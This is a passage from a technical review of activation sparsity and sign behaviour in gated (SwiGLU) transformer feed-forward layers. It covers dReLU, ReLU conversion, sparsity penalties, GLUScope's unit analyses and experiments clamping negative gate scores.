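### ReLU on both branches

None of these methods changes the function on the linear branch. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, compared both branches in Llama-2-7B and in the same public conversion. The linear scores had the same distribution in both models, and many were negative. Shifted ReLU, which acts only on the gate, raised the share of zeros in that comparison from 67% to just 71%.

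Their alternative, dReLU, applies ReLU to both scores:

$$m = \max(0, g)\,\max(0, l) .$$

The four example units now have coefficients of 6, 0, 0 and 0. A dReLU unit contributes only if both scores are positive, and it never subtracts its value vector. It exactly fits Gerstner and Schütze's description of double checking, in which a unit fires only if the input passes two separate tests. A positive coefficient also shows that both scores are positive, which it does not in SwiGLU.

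In theory, a dReLU layer could need twice as many units to reproduce a ReLU-gated layer exactly. By the earlier splitting formula, a unit with a ReLU gate is equivalent to two entries with opposite contents, and a dReLU unit keeps only one of them. But when Song and colleagues trained two 300-million-parameter models from scratch on 5 billion tokens, dReLU performed about as well as SwiGLU. The final training loss was 3.154 with dReLU and 3.146 with SwiGLU, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 28.45 and 28.48, respectively. This suggests that a small model doesn't need units that can both add and subtract. However, 5 billion tokens is very little training, and an advantage for signed units might appear only with more.

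They also kept only the largest coefficients in each model and measured perplexity again:

| Coefficients set to zero | dReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.45 | 28.48 |
| 50% | 28.45 | 28.62 |
| 80% | 28.45 | 36.28 |
| 85% | 28.65 | 48.55 |
| 90% | 29.19 | 112.36 |

The SwiGLU model tolerates far fewer zeros than the larger SwiGLU models in earlier experiments, which fits Szatkowski and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to tolerate more. The dReLU model performs no worse with 80% of its coefficients removed, most likely because those coefficients were already zero.

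Song and colleagues converted Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-47B to dReLU and then trained them on 150 billion tokens, five times as many as Mirzadeh and colleagues had used for their first stage. After this training, on average 90% of the coefficients in Mistral's layers and 85% of those in Mixtral's experts were zero. Including the units in experts that the router left out, about 97% of Mixtral's units were inactive for each token.

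The converted Mistral scored about two points higher than the original on average over six benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the score rose from 40.2 to 50.8. After the conversion, the developers had fine-tuned the model on data that included maths word problems. The average over the other five tests barely changed, from 66.1 to 66.2. WinoGrande fell by 3.1 points and HellaSwag by 1.2, while MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 1.2. The conversion seems to have preserved the model's overall ability without improving it.

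dReLU changes a trained SwiGLU model much more than a ReLU gate does. A ReLU gate changes each gate activation by at most 0.278. When the gate score is 2 and the linear score is −3, dReLU changes the coefficient from −5.28 to zero, and the size of this change has no upper limit for other scores.

Chance also partly determines which half of a unit dReLU deletes. A SwiGLU unit and its sign-flipped version behave identically, so training doesn't favor either, but dReLU would keep a different half of each. Before the swap, a developer could choose the sign of every unit so that dReLU keeps the more useful half.

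### Comparing activation functions from scratch

Conversion mixes the effect of an activation function with the effect of changing it midway. In the paper that introduced the CETT measure, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training models of the same size with the same recipe, using ReLU, squared ReLU, ReGLU or SwiGLU. They report that the models with squared ReLU and ReGLU performed about as well as the one with SwiGLU. Squared ReLU offered the best trade-off between performance and sparsity, losing less than 0.1% of performance at close to 90% sparsity.

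A small separate network could predict the active units more accurately in the ungated models (ReLU and squared ReLU) than in the gated ones. The ungated models were also more likely to use similar units for consecutive tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues had seen the same reuse in OPT-6.7B, where about half of the units stayed at zero throughout the first 150 tokens of a text. If units were active independently of one another and of earlier tokens, a layer with 97% zeros per token would have only about 1% of its units still unused after 150 tokens. Many active units apparently respond to something that persists over a passage, such as its topic, rather than to single words. Some of the unused units may never be active on any text.

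Squared ReLU has a simple relationship to gating. A ReGLU unit whose gate weights and linear-score weights are identical has the same score $z$ on both branches, so its coefficient is

$$\max(0, z)\, z = \max(0, z)^2 .$$

The coefficient can't be negative because the two scores can't have different signs. So the function with the best trade-off in this comparison also has both properties that suit the memory reading. Zhang and colleagues chose it for efficiency and did not test whether its units were easier to interpret.

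### A ReLU gate and a penalty from the start

More recent work trains the sparsity in from the beginning. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, describe gated models with a ReLU gate and a penalty similar to ProSparse's, with constant weight throughout training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{TN} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| m_{t,i}^{(k)} \right| ,$$

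where $K$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens in the batch, $N$ the number of units per layer, and $m_{t,i}^{(k)}$ the coefficient of unit $i$ on token $t$ in layer $k$. The penalty is thus $\lambda$ times the average absolute coefficient.

The models have 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 billion parameters and were trained on about 10 to 40 billion tokens. The main comparison with SiLU uses the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 5,632 units per layer. Accuracy is an average over seven multiple-choice tests.

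| Gate function | Penalty weight | Nonzero units per layer | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0 | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

A ReLU gate alone gives about 84% zeros, and the penalty raises this to 99.5%. Cetin and colleagues call the loss in performance negligible, which is truer of accuracy than of cross-entropy. The penalized model's cross-entropy is 0.057 higher than the SiLU model's, which corresponds to 5.9% higher perplexity. The ReLU gate accounts for 1.5 percentage points of this increase, and the penalty for most of the rest. In Shazeer's experiments, replacing an ungated ReLU layer with SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity by 0.041, so the sparse model's loss is comparable to the gain from gating. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data and model sizes.

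Larger models were sparser, with the average number of nonzero coefficients per layer falling from 39 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 2 billion. Their accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of the unpenalized ReLU models or slightly above it. Raising the penalty weight by half, to 0.00003, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

On the memory view, these models use the fewest entries per token. With 29 active units in each of its 28 layers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model uses about 800 value vectors for a typical token, whereas a single Llama-3-8B layer uses thousands. The maximum number of active units in a layer is often more than ten times the mean. Common tokens with the fewest active units include parts of web addresses, such as "doi" and "gov", and beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Those with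 the most include "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". This is consistent with the layers retrieving more information when there is more to look up, although harder predictions could require more units for other reasons.

The list still contains subtractions, because only the gate has a ReLU. Cetin and colleagues also trained ungated ReLU models of the same size, whose coefficients can't be negative. With the same penalty weight, these scored 46.5%, compared with 46.2% for the gated ones. At this scale, a developer could have both sparsity and non-negative coefficients without a measurable loss of accuracy, though Cetin and colleagues note that gates might show an advantage only with more training data.

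Sparsity at this level left more than 30% of the units permanently inactive. These dead units account for part of the 99.5%, as in the first layer that Wild and Anderson examined. The paper tests two remedies. One nudges the gate weights of inactive units back towards random values after every training step. It almost eliminated the dead units while leaving the average at 29 nonzero coefficients and raising accuracy to 46.6%. Almost all the zeros in that model therefore come from working units that are inactive for a particular input.

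The other remedy is to train for 5,000 steps without any penalty and then introduce the penalty gradually, much as ProSparse does with a finished model. This run also had few dead units, but it ended with 108 nonzero coefficients per layer despite a penalty weight 15 times as large. A model that first learns to use many units at once seems harder to make sparse than one that never does.

### Training SwiGLU's own gates to select units

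*SGA-Sparse* obtains zeros while keeping SiLU, by training the model to use only $k$ units for each token. The layer selects the units whose gate activations are largest in absolute value, $|\mathrm{SiLU}(g)|$, sets the coefficients of the others to zero, and computes the rest as usual. All the weights are trained on the language-modelling loss. A token contributes no gradient to the units it leaves out, but other tokens can still select them.

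The method took about 30 billion tokens per model. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in parentheses.

| Model | Original | 75% of units at zero | 85% of units at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.9 (9.7) | 54.7 (12.4) | 54.1 (12.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.6 (7.8) | 61.5 (9.6) | 61.2 (9.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7 (6.2) | 66.0 (7.9) | 65.0 (8.1) |

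Accuracy falls by at most 2.7 points, but perplexity rises by 23–31%. Perplexity is almost the same with 75% and 85% zeros, so sparsity may not be the main cause of the rise. Adapting to the training text, which came from the web, could have made the models worse at predicting Wikipedia and better at other tasks. On ARC-Easy, for example, the 1B model with 75% zeros improved from 60.4 to 67.4. Training a dense copy on the same tokens would separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of the training text.

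Training also reversed the advantage that selecting units by linear score has over selecting by gate activation in frozen models. At 85% sparsity, the untrained Llama-3.2-3B averaged 47.3 with the linear score and 37.5 with the gate. When *SGA-Sparse* trained both versions, the gate version overtook the linear-score version after about 2.5 billion tokens. After 30 billion, the gate version led by 61.2 to 59.8 in the 3B model and by 65.0 to 63.9 in the 8B model, while the two 1B versions were nearly equal. The gate version also scored higher in Qwen-3.5-4B after training.

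The paper tentatively explains the reversal by suggesting that SiLU suits selection because it has a lower bound, while a linear score used for selection must both rank the units and carry the size of their contributions. Whatever its cause, the reversal shows that training can turn the gate weights into the key, even though the thresholding results count against treating them as the key in ordinary SwiGLU models. Which weights act as the key therefore depends on the particular trained model and can't be determined from the SwiGLU formula alone.

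With the same 20 billion tokens and 85% of units at zero, *SGA-Sparse* scored 53.9 on the 1B model and 60.8 on the 3B model, while ReLU conversion scored 51.3 and 59.8. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ReLU because it fixes the number of active units per token, which normally varies in a ReLU layer. At 85% sparsity, the 8B model still has about 2,150 active units per layer, far more than the 29 in the penalized ReLU model.

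### Zeros and signs, design by design

The designs give these coefficients for the four example units. The column headings show the gate score and the linear score.

| Design | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | (−1, 4) | (−1, −4) | Exact zeros? | Single sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 5.28 | −5.28 | −1.08 | 1.08 | no | no |
| ReLU on the gate, with or without a penalty | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
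| Shifted ReLU on the gate, $b = 1$ | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| ReLU on the gate with threshold raised to 0.1 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| SwiGLU, top two units by gate activation | 5.28 | −5.28 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| ReLU on both branches (dReLU) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| No gate, ReLU of the first score | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| No gate, squared ReLU of the first score | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

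The threshold of 0.1 is only an example. Every design except SwiGLU produces zeros, and every design that leaves the linear branch unrestricted allows negative coefficients. Producing more zeros doesn't rule out negative coefficients. The model with 99.5% zeros can still subtract entries, while the dReLU version of Mistral, with 90% zeros, can't.

Selecting units by the absolute value of SwiGLU's gate activation can also keep some with a negative gate score, though the example doesn't show this. If fewer than $k$ gate activations are above 0.278, some negative ones may be in the top $k$. A ReLU gate prevents this for every token.

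### Whether conversion preserves the units

Using a converted model to interpret the original makes sense only if the units keep their roles. There is some reason to expect this from the simplest conversions, which start from the original weights, change each gate activation by at most 0.278, and need relatively little further training. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the stable score distributions may mean the network's behaviour doesn't change as it becomes sparse.

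But these distributions pool all the units in a layer. If a unit that responds to chemistry and one that responds to sport exchanged roles during training, the pooled distribution and the share of zeros would look the same. Stable distributions show that the layer as a whole works in a similar range, but individual units may have come to respond to different text.

Stronger interventions probably change the model more. ProSparse's penalty raised the share of zeros in Llama-2-7B from 67.0% after plain conversion to 88.1%. If the two models were otherwise alike, nearly two-thirds of the coefficients that plain conversion left active had become zero. Many units must therefore have become more selective or gone out of use. The models in *SGA-Sparse* perform best near the sparsity at which they were trained, and restoring units that training had excluded lowers their accuracy. In the original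 models, many small coefficients supplied a small, useful correction, but the excluded units no longer do.

A direct test would compare units one by one. Conversion leaves the numbering of the units intact, so an experimenter can compare unit $i$ before and after without first searching for a match. One measure is the cosine similarity between the unit's old and new value vectors, which shows whether its contents have changed. Another is the correlation between its old and new coefficients over the same text,

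$$\rho_i = \mathrm{corr}\big(m_i(x),\; m_i'(x')\big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs that the two models compute for the same token. This shows whether the unit still responds to the same contexts.

The correlation needs a baseline because the new function lowers it even if no weight changes. If both scores are independent and standard normal, a ReLU gate alone gives a correlation of about 0.96 with the SwiGLU coefficient, and dReLU gives about 0.72. Real scores have other distributions, so an experimenter would compute the baseline by running the original model with the new function before any further training. A correlation close to this baseline after training would indicate that the unit had kept its role, while a much lower correlation would indicate that it had learned a new role.

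Any further training also changes the weights, so the experiment needs the original SwiGLU model as a control, trained on the same tokens with its activation function unchanged. Only the difference between the converted model and the control would be due to ReLU. Finally, one could repeat Geva and colleagues' procedure on both versions of a unit to see whether the texts with the highest coefficients share the same pattern. For dReLU, one could also check the texts where the original unit had its most negative coefficients, to see whether another unit now performs that subtraction.

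## What negative scores and coefficients do

Models converted to ReLU perform nearly as well as the originals, even though ReLU outputs zero for every negative gate score. However, the converted models were trained further, which may have moved the lost functions into other units. Learning what negative values do in an ordinary SwiGLU model therefore requires examining or altering them without changing the weights.

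### Two sources of negative coefficients

A negative coefficient comes from either an open gate (a positive gate score) and a negative linear score, or a slightly negative gate score and a positive linear score. Large negative coefficients come mainly from open gates, because a negative gate score gives an activation of at most 0.278 in size, about the same size as a gate score of 0.46 gives.

A negative gate score gives a positive coefficient when the linear score is also negative. Setting negative gate scores to zero therefore removes small coefficients of both signs but leaves the large negative ones. This experiment tests whether the model uses SiLU's dip below zero, but not whether it needs to subtract value vectors, because most of the total subtraction comes from positive gate scores paired with negative linear scores.

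### Why a unit's sign is a convention

Suppose one reverses a unit's linear-score weights and its value vector together. The unit's contribution to the layer becomes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\big((-w_{\text{in}}) \cdot x\big)\,(-v) \;=\; \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, v ,$$

because the two minus signs cancel. The equality holds for every input and for any activation function on the gate, so it covers GEGLU and ReGLU as well. One can flip each unit independently of the others, which means that a layer with $N$ units has $2^N$ versions that compute exactly the same output. In half of them, a given unit's coefficient on a given token is positive, and in the other half it is negative.

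The gate weights have no such freedom. Since $\sigma(g) + \sigma(-g) = 1$,

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(-g) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) - g ,$$

which is neither $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ nor its negative, so no change of sign elsewhere can undo a reversal of the gate. The sign of the gate score is a fact about the network. The sign of the linear score, and with it the sign of the coefficient, means something only once one has also said which way the value vector points.

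Ungated units lack this symmetry for the same reason the gate does. In a ReLU or GELU layer, "the unit fires positively" has a definite meaning, so Geva and colleagues could reasonably collect each unit's highest-coefficient texts. Applied to a SwiGLU unit, the same procedure misses the strong negative responses, and chance at initialization determines which responses are negative.

### One unit, two descriptions

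Two accounts of unit 31.9634 in OLMo-7B (unit 9634 in the last layer, with layers numbered from zero) illustrate the problem. In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze described its value vector as pointing away from the word "again", while *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes it as pointing towards "again".

GLUScope is a tool for inspecting gated units by sign case. To build it, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, a SwiGLU model with public training data, on slightly more than 20 million tokens of that data, in 45,734 texts. For every unit, they counted how often each of the four sign cases occurred. Within each case, they recorded the average and the 16 most extreme values of the gate score, gate activation, linear score and coefficient, with the texts that produced them. A tool that kept only the highest coefficients overall would mostly show texts on which the gate was open.

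The two accounts of the unit compare as follows:

| | 2025 description | 2026 description |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | points away from "again" | points towards "again" |
| Gate weights and linear-score weights | roughly opposite (cosine −0.72) | highly similar |
| Next token is "meanwhile" or "instead" | both scores positive, coefficient positive | gate positive, linear negative, coefficient negative |
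| "Again" is a plausible next token | gate negative, linear positive, coefficient negative | both scores negative, coefficient positive |

Reversing the signs of the linear-score weights and the value vector changes every entry in the middle column to the one on its right. The unit has the same effect on the residual stream in both columns, pushing it away from "again" before words like "meanwhile" and towards "again" after words like "once".

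The most likely reason for the switch is that GLUScope preprocesses the weights, though it refers to earlier work for the details. In a later paper on a related question, *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) write that Gerstner and colleagues compare weights "with the gate's sign gauged away". A rule that flips a unit whenever its gate weights and linear-score weights point in opposing directions would fit this phrase and would turn the cosine of −0.72 into 0.72. This rule is an inference, but the match in every row makes another explanation unlikely.

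The contexts in which "again" is plausible occur with a negative gate score, so a reader who treats SiLU as ReLU would consider the unit off. In the 2026 signs, this case covers 17.34% of tokens and its coefficients reach at most 1.58, while the unit's extremes over all tokens are 3.48 and −5.12. SiLU of a negative score can't exceed 0.278 in size, so a coefficient of 1.58 requires a linear score of at least 5.7 in size. In the two cases where the linear score is positive, the texts with the largest coefficients have no obvious pattern. For instance, the highest coefficient of all is on the word "door" and the next highest is on the end of "volcanoes".

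Both sets of input weights point away from "again", so a residual stream that leans towards the word makes both scores negative, and the unit adds more of it. Among negative gate scores, the gate activation is largest in size at a score of about −1.28, and it shrinks to about −0.03 by a score of −5. The formula therefore suggests that the unit strengthens "again" when the residual stream leans moderately towards it, and does almost nothing when the gate score is strongly negative, as it would be if the stream already leaned strongly towards the word. A ReLU gate with the same weights could not do this, because it outputs zero for every negative score.

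### How often each sign case occurs

If the gate weights and linear-score weights are perpendicular, and the inputs are centred on zero and isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction), each of the four sign cases would cover 25% of tokens as a baseline. The signs depend only on the part of the input in the plane of the two weight vectors, and the direction of that part is uniform around a circle. Each score is positive on half the circle, and the two halves are at right angles, so they overlap in a quarter.

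With an angle $\theta$ between the weight vectors, the overlap becomes a wedge of $180° - \theta$, so

$$P(g>0,\, l>0) = P(g<0,\, l<0) = \frac{180° - \theta}{360°}, \qquad P(g>0,\, l<0) = P(g<0,\, l>0) = \frac{\theta}{360°} .$$

For the "again" unit, a cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44°. At that angle, its gate and linear scores should have the same sign on about 75% of tokens, and a positive gate score should occur with a negative linear score on about 12%. Gerstner and Schütze had also expected mostly matching signs, but they measured 67.7% for this combination of positive gate and negative linear scores, far above even the 25% expected at a 90° angle.

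The discrepancy probably comes from assuming centred inputs. If the average input is not zero, each unit's average score can also be nonzero, and a modest shift in that average changes the frequencies a lot. The "again" unit's linear score is negative on 85.0% of tokens. If that score followed a normal distribution, its average would be only about one standard deviation below zero.

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) examined this effect in Phi-2, a Microsoft model without gates. Each unit's average score, divided by the standard deviation of its scores, correlated at 0.987 to 0.994 with the share of tokens on which the score was positive. Yet the component of a unit's input weights along the average input made up only 0.5–1.4% of their squared length. This small component can thus largely fix how often a score is positive, while the rest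 of the weights determine what the unit responds to. If gated models behave similarly, a sign case that covers two-thirds of tokens need not be the one that carries the unit's meaning, as with the "again" unit.

### Weights in twelve models

To describe all the units in a model, Gerstner and Schütze compared weights instead of activations. For 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, they computed the cosine similarities between each unit's gate weights, linear-score weights and value vector. Flipping a unit leaves the cosine between linear-score weights and value vector unchanged but reverses the cosine of either with the gate weights. They therefore used the sign of the former and only the size of the latter. With a cut-off of 0.5 for a clear similarity, this gives six classes:

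| Linear-score weights and value vector | Value vector also lies along the gate weights | Value vector does not lie along the gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment unit detects a direction and adds more of it, while a depletion unit reduces it. In the conditional versions, the gate tests for something else, as in the earlier example of a unit that strengthens "review" if a verb comes next. A proportional change unit writes along the direction its gate detects, and the linear score sets the amount and sign. An orthogonal output unit writes in a direction that neither set of input weights detects.

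In Llama-3.2-3B, which the paper treats as representative, about 25% of units belong to one of the first five classes, rising to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment units, so they make up at least a fifth of all units in the model. Two random vectors with 3,000 coordinates typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so chance can't explain a fifth of units having a cosine above 0.5. Most units below that cut-off also have positive cosines. They form a cluster centred above zero, which moves below zero in the last few layers. All 12 models follow this pattern, with enrichment in the early-middle layers and a drift towards depletion at the end.

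For most units, the gate weights and linear-score weights are close to perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze connect this to double checking, in which the two sets of weights detect the same concept in different ways. But random weights would also be close to perpendicular, so the cosines alone can't show that a unit double-checks anything. The evidence comes from individual units. In one, both sets of weights respond when "well" is a likely next word, and the unit's coefficient was highest on "Oh", just before "well".

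Gerstner and Schütze studied six such units closely, one from each class. Besides the "again" unit, one other performs its clearest function when its coefficient is negative. It promotes "when" if the model is not yet predicting that word but is predicting something related to time. Under the 2025 paper's sign convention, it subtracts a value vector that points away from "when". If the model is predicting neither, the coefficient is positive and the unit suppresses "when" further.

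For many of the units studied, one extreme was much larger than the other and often easier to interpret. This partly favours the memory view, on which a unit might have one useful sign and one that is a by-product. It doesn't establish which sign is useful, however. For the "again" unit, the clearest texts were at neither extreme.

The six units are a poor sample of the model's units. Gerstner and Schütze searched only among units whose value vectors promote or suppress a specific set of tokens, and in most classes they chose the unit whose value vector stood out most for a few tokens. All six are in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that one could accuse them of cherry-picking and that the interpretations may not carry over to earlier layers or to units with several meanings. One unit that uses the negative side of SiLU proves that such units exist, but experiments on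 whole layers are needed to measure how much the model depends on them.

### Many closed gates at once

A name like "conditional enrichment" describes what a unit does when its gate is open, but at a slightly negative gate score the same unit weakly does the opposite. For example, a unit might have linear-score weights and a value vector that both equal a vector $u$ of length 1, and gate weights perpendicular to $u$. If an earlier layer adds $u$ to this layer's input, the unit's output changes by $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is the gate score, so the unit adds another $1.76\,u$ at a gate score of 2 and subtracts $0.27\,u$ at −1.

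Closed gates are common. About 60% of gate scores in the original Llama 7B were negative, by the estimate from the ReLU conversions. Gerstner and Schütze also report a strong correlation in OLMo-7B: the more similar a unit's linear-score weights are to its value vector, the less often its gate score tends to be positive. This means that the units that would enrich the stream most when open tend to be closed on more tokens.

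*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) found that, in the models it examined, a feed-forward layer partly cancels what the previous one wrote to the residual stream. The paper divided the units of gated models into four groups, by whether the gate was open or closed and by whether the unit strengthens or weakens the direction it reads. In every gated model, units with closed gates and strengthening weights accounted for 71% to 140% of the cancellation. The share can exceed 100% because strengthening units with open gates reduced the cancellation. Units with closed gates and weakening weights contributed almost nothing.

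Models without gates also cancel the previous layer's output, but with the opposite arrangement of weights. In GPT-2 and the small model Pythia-160m, the cancellation came from active units whose value vectors oppose their input weights. Oh and colleagues found a similar arrangement in ungated models they trained. In the largest, with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of units had a value vector pointing against the direction the unit responds to, compared with half at initialization. Their measure tracks how a unit's output changes with its input. They warn that in gated models it can disagree with the raw weights, because a closed gate reverses the sign.

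This helps explain a discrepancy that Gerstner and Schütze noticed. Gurnee and colleagues found depletion units mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, which has no gates, whereas the same layers of gated models contain many enrichment units. If closed gates turn enrichment units into weak depletion units, the two designs differ more in their weights than in what they compute.

The cancellation is hard to fit into the memory view because it comes from many units with closed gates, which that view would count as non-matches. But the cancellation may not matter much for predictions. A ReLU gate makes every closed unit contribute exactly zero, so ReLU-gated models must either produce the cancellation in some other way or lack it, and they predict text almost as well as SwiGLU models.

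### Setting negative gate scores to zero

A direct way to test the negative side of SiLU is to set negative gate scores to zero, leave positive ones unchanged, and see what the model can no longer do. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, for a chosen set of units in each layer:

$$g_i' = \begin{cases} \max(0, g_i) & \text{if unit } i \text{ is in the chosen set} \\ g_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

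They chose units by the shape of their gate scores. For each unit, they collected its scores on a test set of Wikipedia text and rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between these scores and a standard bell curve. In its simplest form, this distance is the average amount by which one would have to move the values to turn one distribution into the other:

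$$W = \int_0^1 \left| F^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(q) \right| dq ,$$

where $F^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the unit's scores fall, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the same for the bell curve. The units with the largest distances are called Wasserstein neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% amounts to about 143 of the 14,336 units in each layer. Their departures from the bell curve lie mostly on the negative side.

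Earlier work found that these units map similar inputs to very different scores. Kong and colleagues measure this by drawing random pairs of inputs and dividing the distance between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs, after normalizing both. This measure and the Wasserstein distance rank largely the same units highest. In each layer of Llama, 67–83% of the units in the top 1% by either measure were in the top 1% by both. Selecting units by either measure led to the same conclusions.

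Kong and colleagues found that clamping the negative gate scores of the top 2% of units in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, as did clamping the top 5% in Qwen. Clamping randomly chosen units had a much smaller effect.

A model with double the perplexity will do worse at many tasks, so worse grammar performance would not by itself link the negative scores to grammar. As a control, Kong and colleagues therefore clamped units in order of increasing Wasserstein distance until perplexity had risen as much as it did from clamping the top 1%. For the benchmark tests, they had to clamp 40% of the units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

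They measured grammar with two sets of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. The two sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is grammatical. A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs across 13 broad categories of English grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs on three kinds of dependency: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. The table also gives the average over eight benchmarks that test science, common sense, reading and truthfulness, calculated from the individual scores.

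| Model | Test | Unmodified | Top 1% clamped | Perplexity-matched control | Random 1% clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | Eight other benchmarks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | Eight other benchmarks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
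| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | Eight other benchmarks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping about 1% of units lowered performance on TSE nearly to chance, while the control, which clamped 40 or 50 times as many, slightly improved it. On the eight other benchmarks, the control did much more harm than clamping the 1%. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two kinds of damage that each impair a different ability.

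The pattern is weaker elsewhere in the table. Scores on BLiMP, which covers far more of English grammar than TSE, fell by only 1.9 to 5.4 points. In Qwen, clamping the Wasserstein units also did slightly more harm than the control on the eight other benchmarks, so there was no double dissociation on average. The evidence that negative gate scores support grammar is strongest for particular dependencies in two of the three models.

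Other measurements also point to grammar. In Llama, the extra loss compared with the control fell on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The early layers were the most sensitive. Clamping only the first four raised the error on words such as "ever" by 20%, and errors accumulated as Kong and colleagues clamped more layers.

In the control, clamping negative gate scores in the most ordinary 40% of Llama's units lowered performance on the eight benchmarks by more than ten points, and accuracy on easy school-science questions fell from 81.1% to 60.4%. Clamping is harmless in a few such units but not in a large share of them. This agrees with the thresholding evidence, where small contributions also mattered collectively.

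### What the clamped scores were doing

Kong and colleagues suggest that Wasserstein units distinguish similar inputs by how negative their scores are. They examined one such unit in Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model, and looked for pairs of tokens with similar inputs but very different scores. Most of the top pairs were function words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the top ten, both scores were negative. GELU keeps such pairs distinct because its output dips below zero and then returns towards zero as the score becomes more negative. It gives −0.17 for a score of −0.75 and −0.004 for a score of −3, whereas ReLU would give zero for both. Under the key-value reading, both tokens would be non-matches, although the unit responds differently to them.

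In all but one layer of Pythia 1.4B, at least 30% of the most separated pairs had two negative scores. Llama 3.1 8B had fewer such pairs, and pairs with one positive and one negative score dominated at every depth. Clamping did more damage in the Llama layers with more doubly negative pairs, but Kong and colleagues treat this only as suggestive, because clamping merges those pairs and leaves the others at least partly distinct. There is therefore good evidence that negative scores matter in gated models, but less evidence for how they work.

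In Pythia's public training checkpoints, the Wasserstein units acquired their unusual distributions within about the first 50 billion tokens. Clamping the same 5% of units at successive checkpoints damaged grammar more as their distributions moved further from a bell curve, while neither control showed much of a trend.

Kong and colleagues also tested different changes to the activation function in the chosen units. Replacing SiLU with ReLU on the positive side only, which slightly enlarges the positive activations, made very little difference. ReLU conversion changes both sides by equal amounts, so in these units at least, the damage before retraining comes mainly from the negative side. Setting the positive activations to zero did more harm than setting the negative ones to zero, as expected, since the positive activations are larger.

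Reversing the sign of the negative gate activations while keeping their size had the largest effect. With 2% of units changed, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. However, reversing an activation changes it by twice as much as clamping it to zero, so comparing the two does not fully isolate the effect of sign. If $e$ is the sum of the affected contributions to a layer's output, clamping shifts the output by $-e$ and reversal shifts it by $-2e$. Tripling the negative activations would be a fairer control, because it would shift the output by $+2e$. If tripling did much less harm than reversal, the direction of the change would be responsible.

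Clamping has a similar ambiguity. A unit whose gate score is usually negative may add a roughly constant amount of its value vector, and setting its activation to zero removes both this constant and any variation between tokens. Xu and colleagues found that a learned constant could undo part of the damage from thresholding. Replacing each unit's negative activations with their average, instead of zero, would show how much of the grammatical damage comes from losing the variation, which is the part that could distinguish "for" from "the".

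None of these tests measures the recall of stored facts. The science questions come closest among the eight benchmarks. With the top 1% clamped, Llama lost about five points on both ARC tests and gained slightly on SciQ. These are multiple-choice questions on common facts, so the test of rarer facts suggested earlier for thresholding would be just as useful for clamped models.

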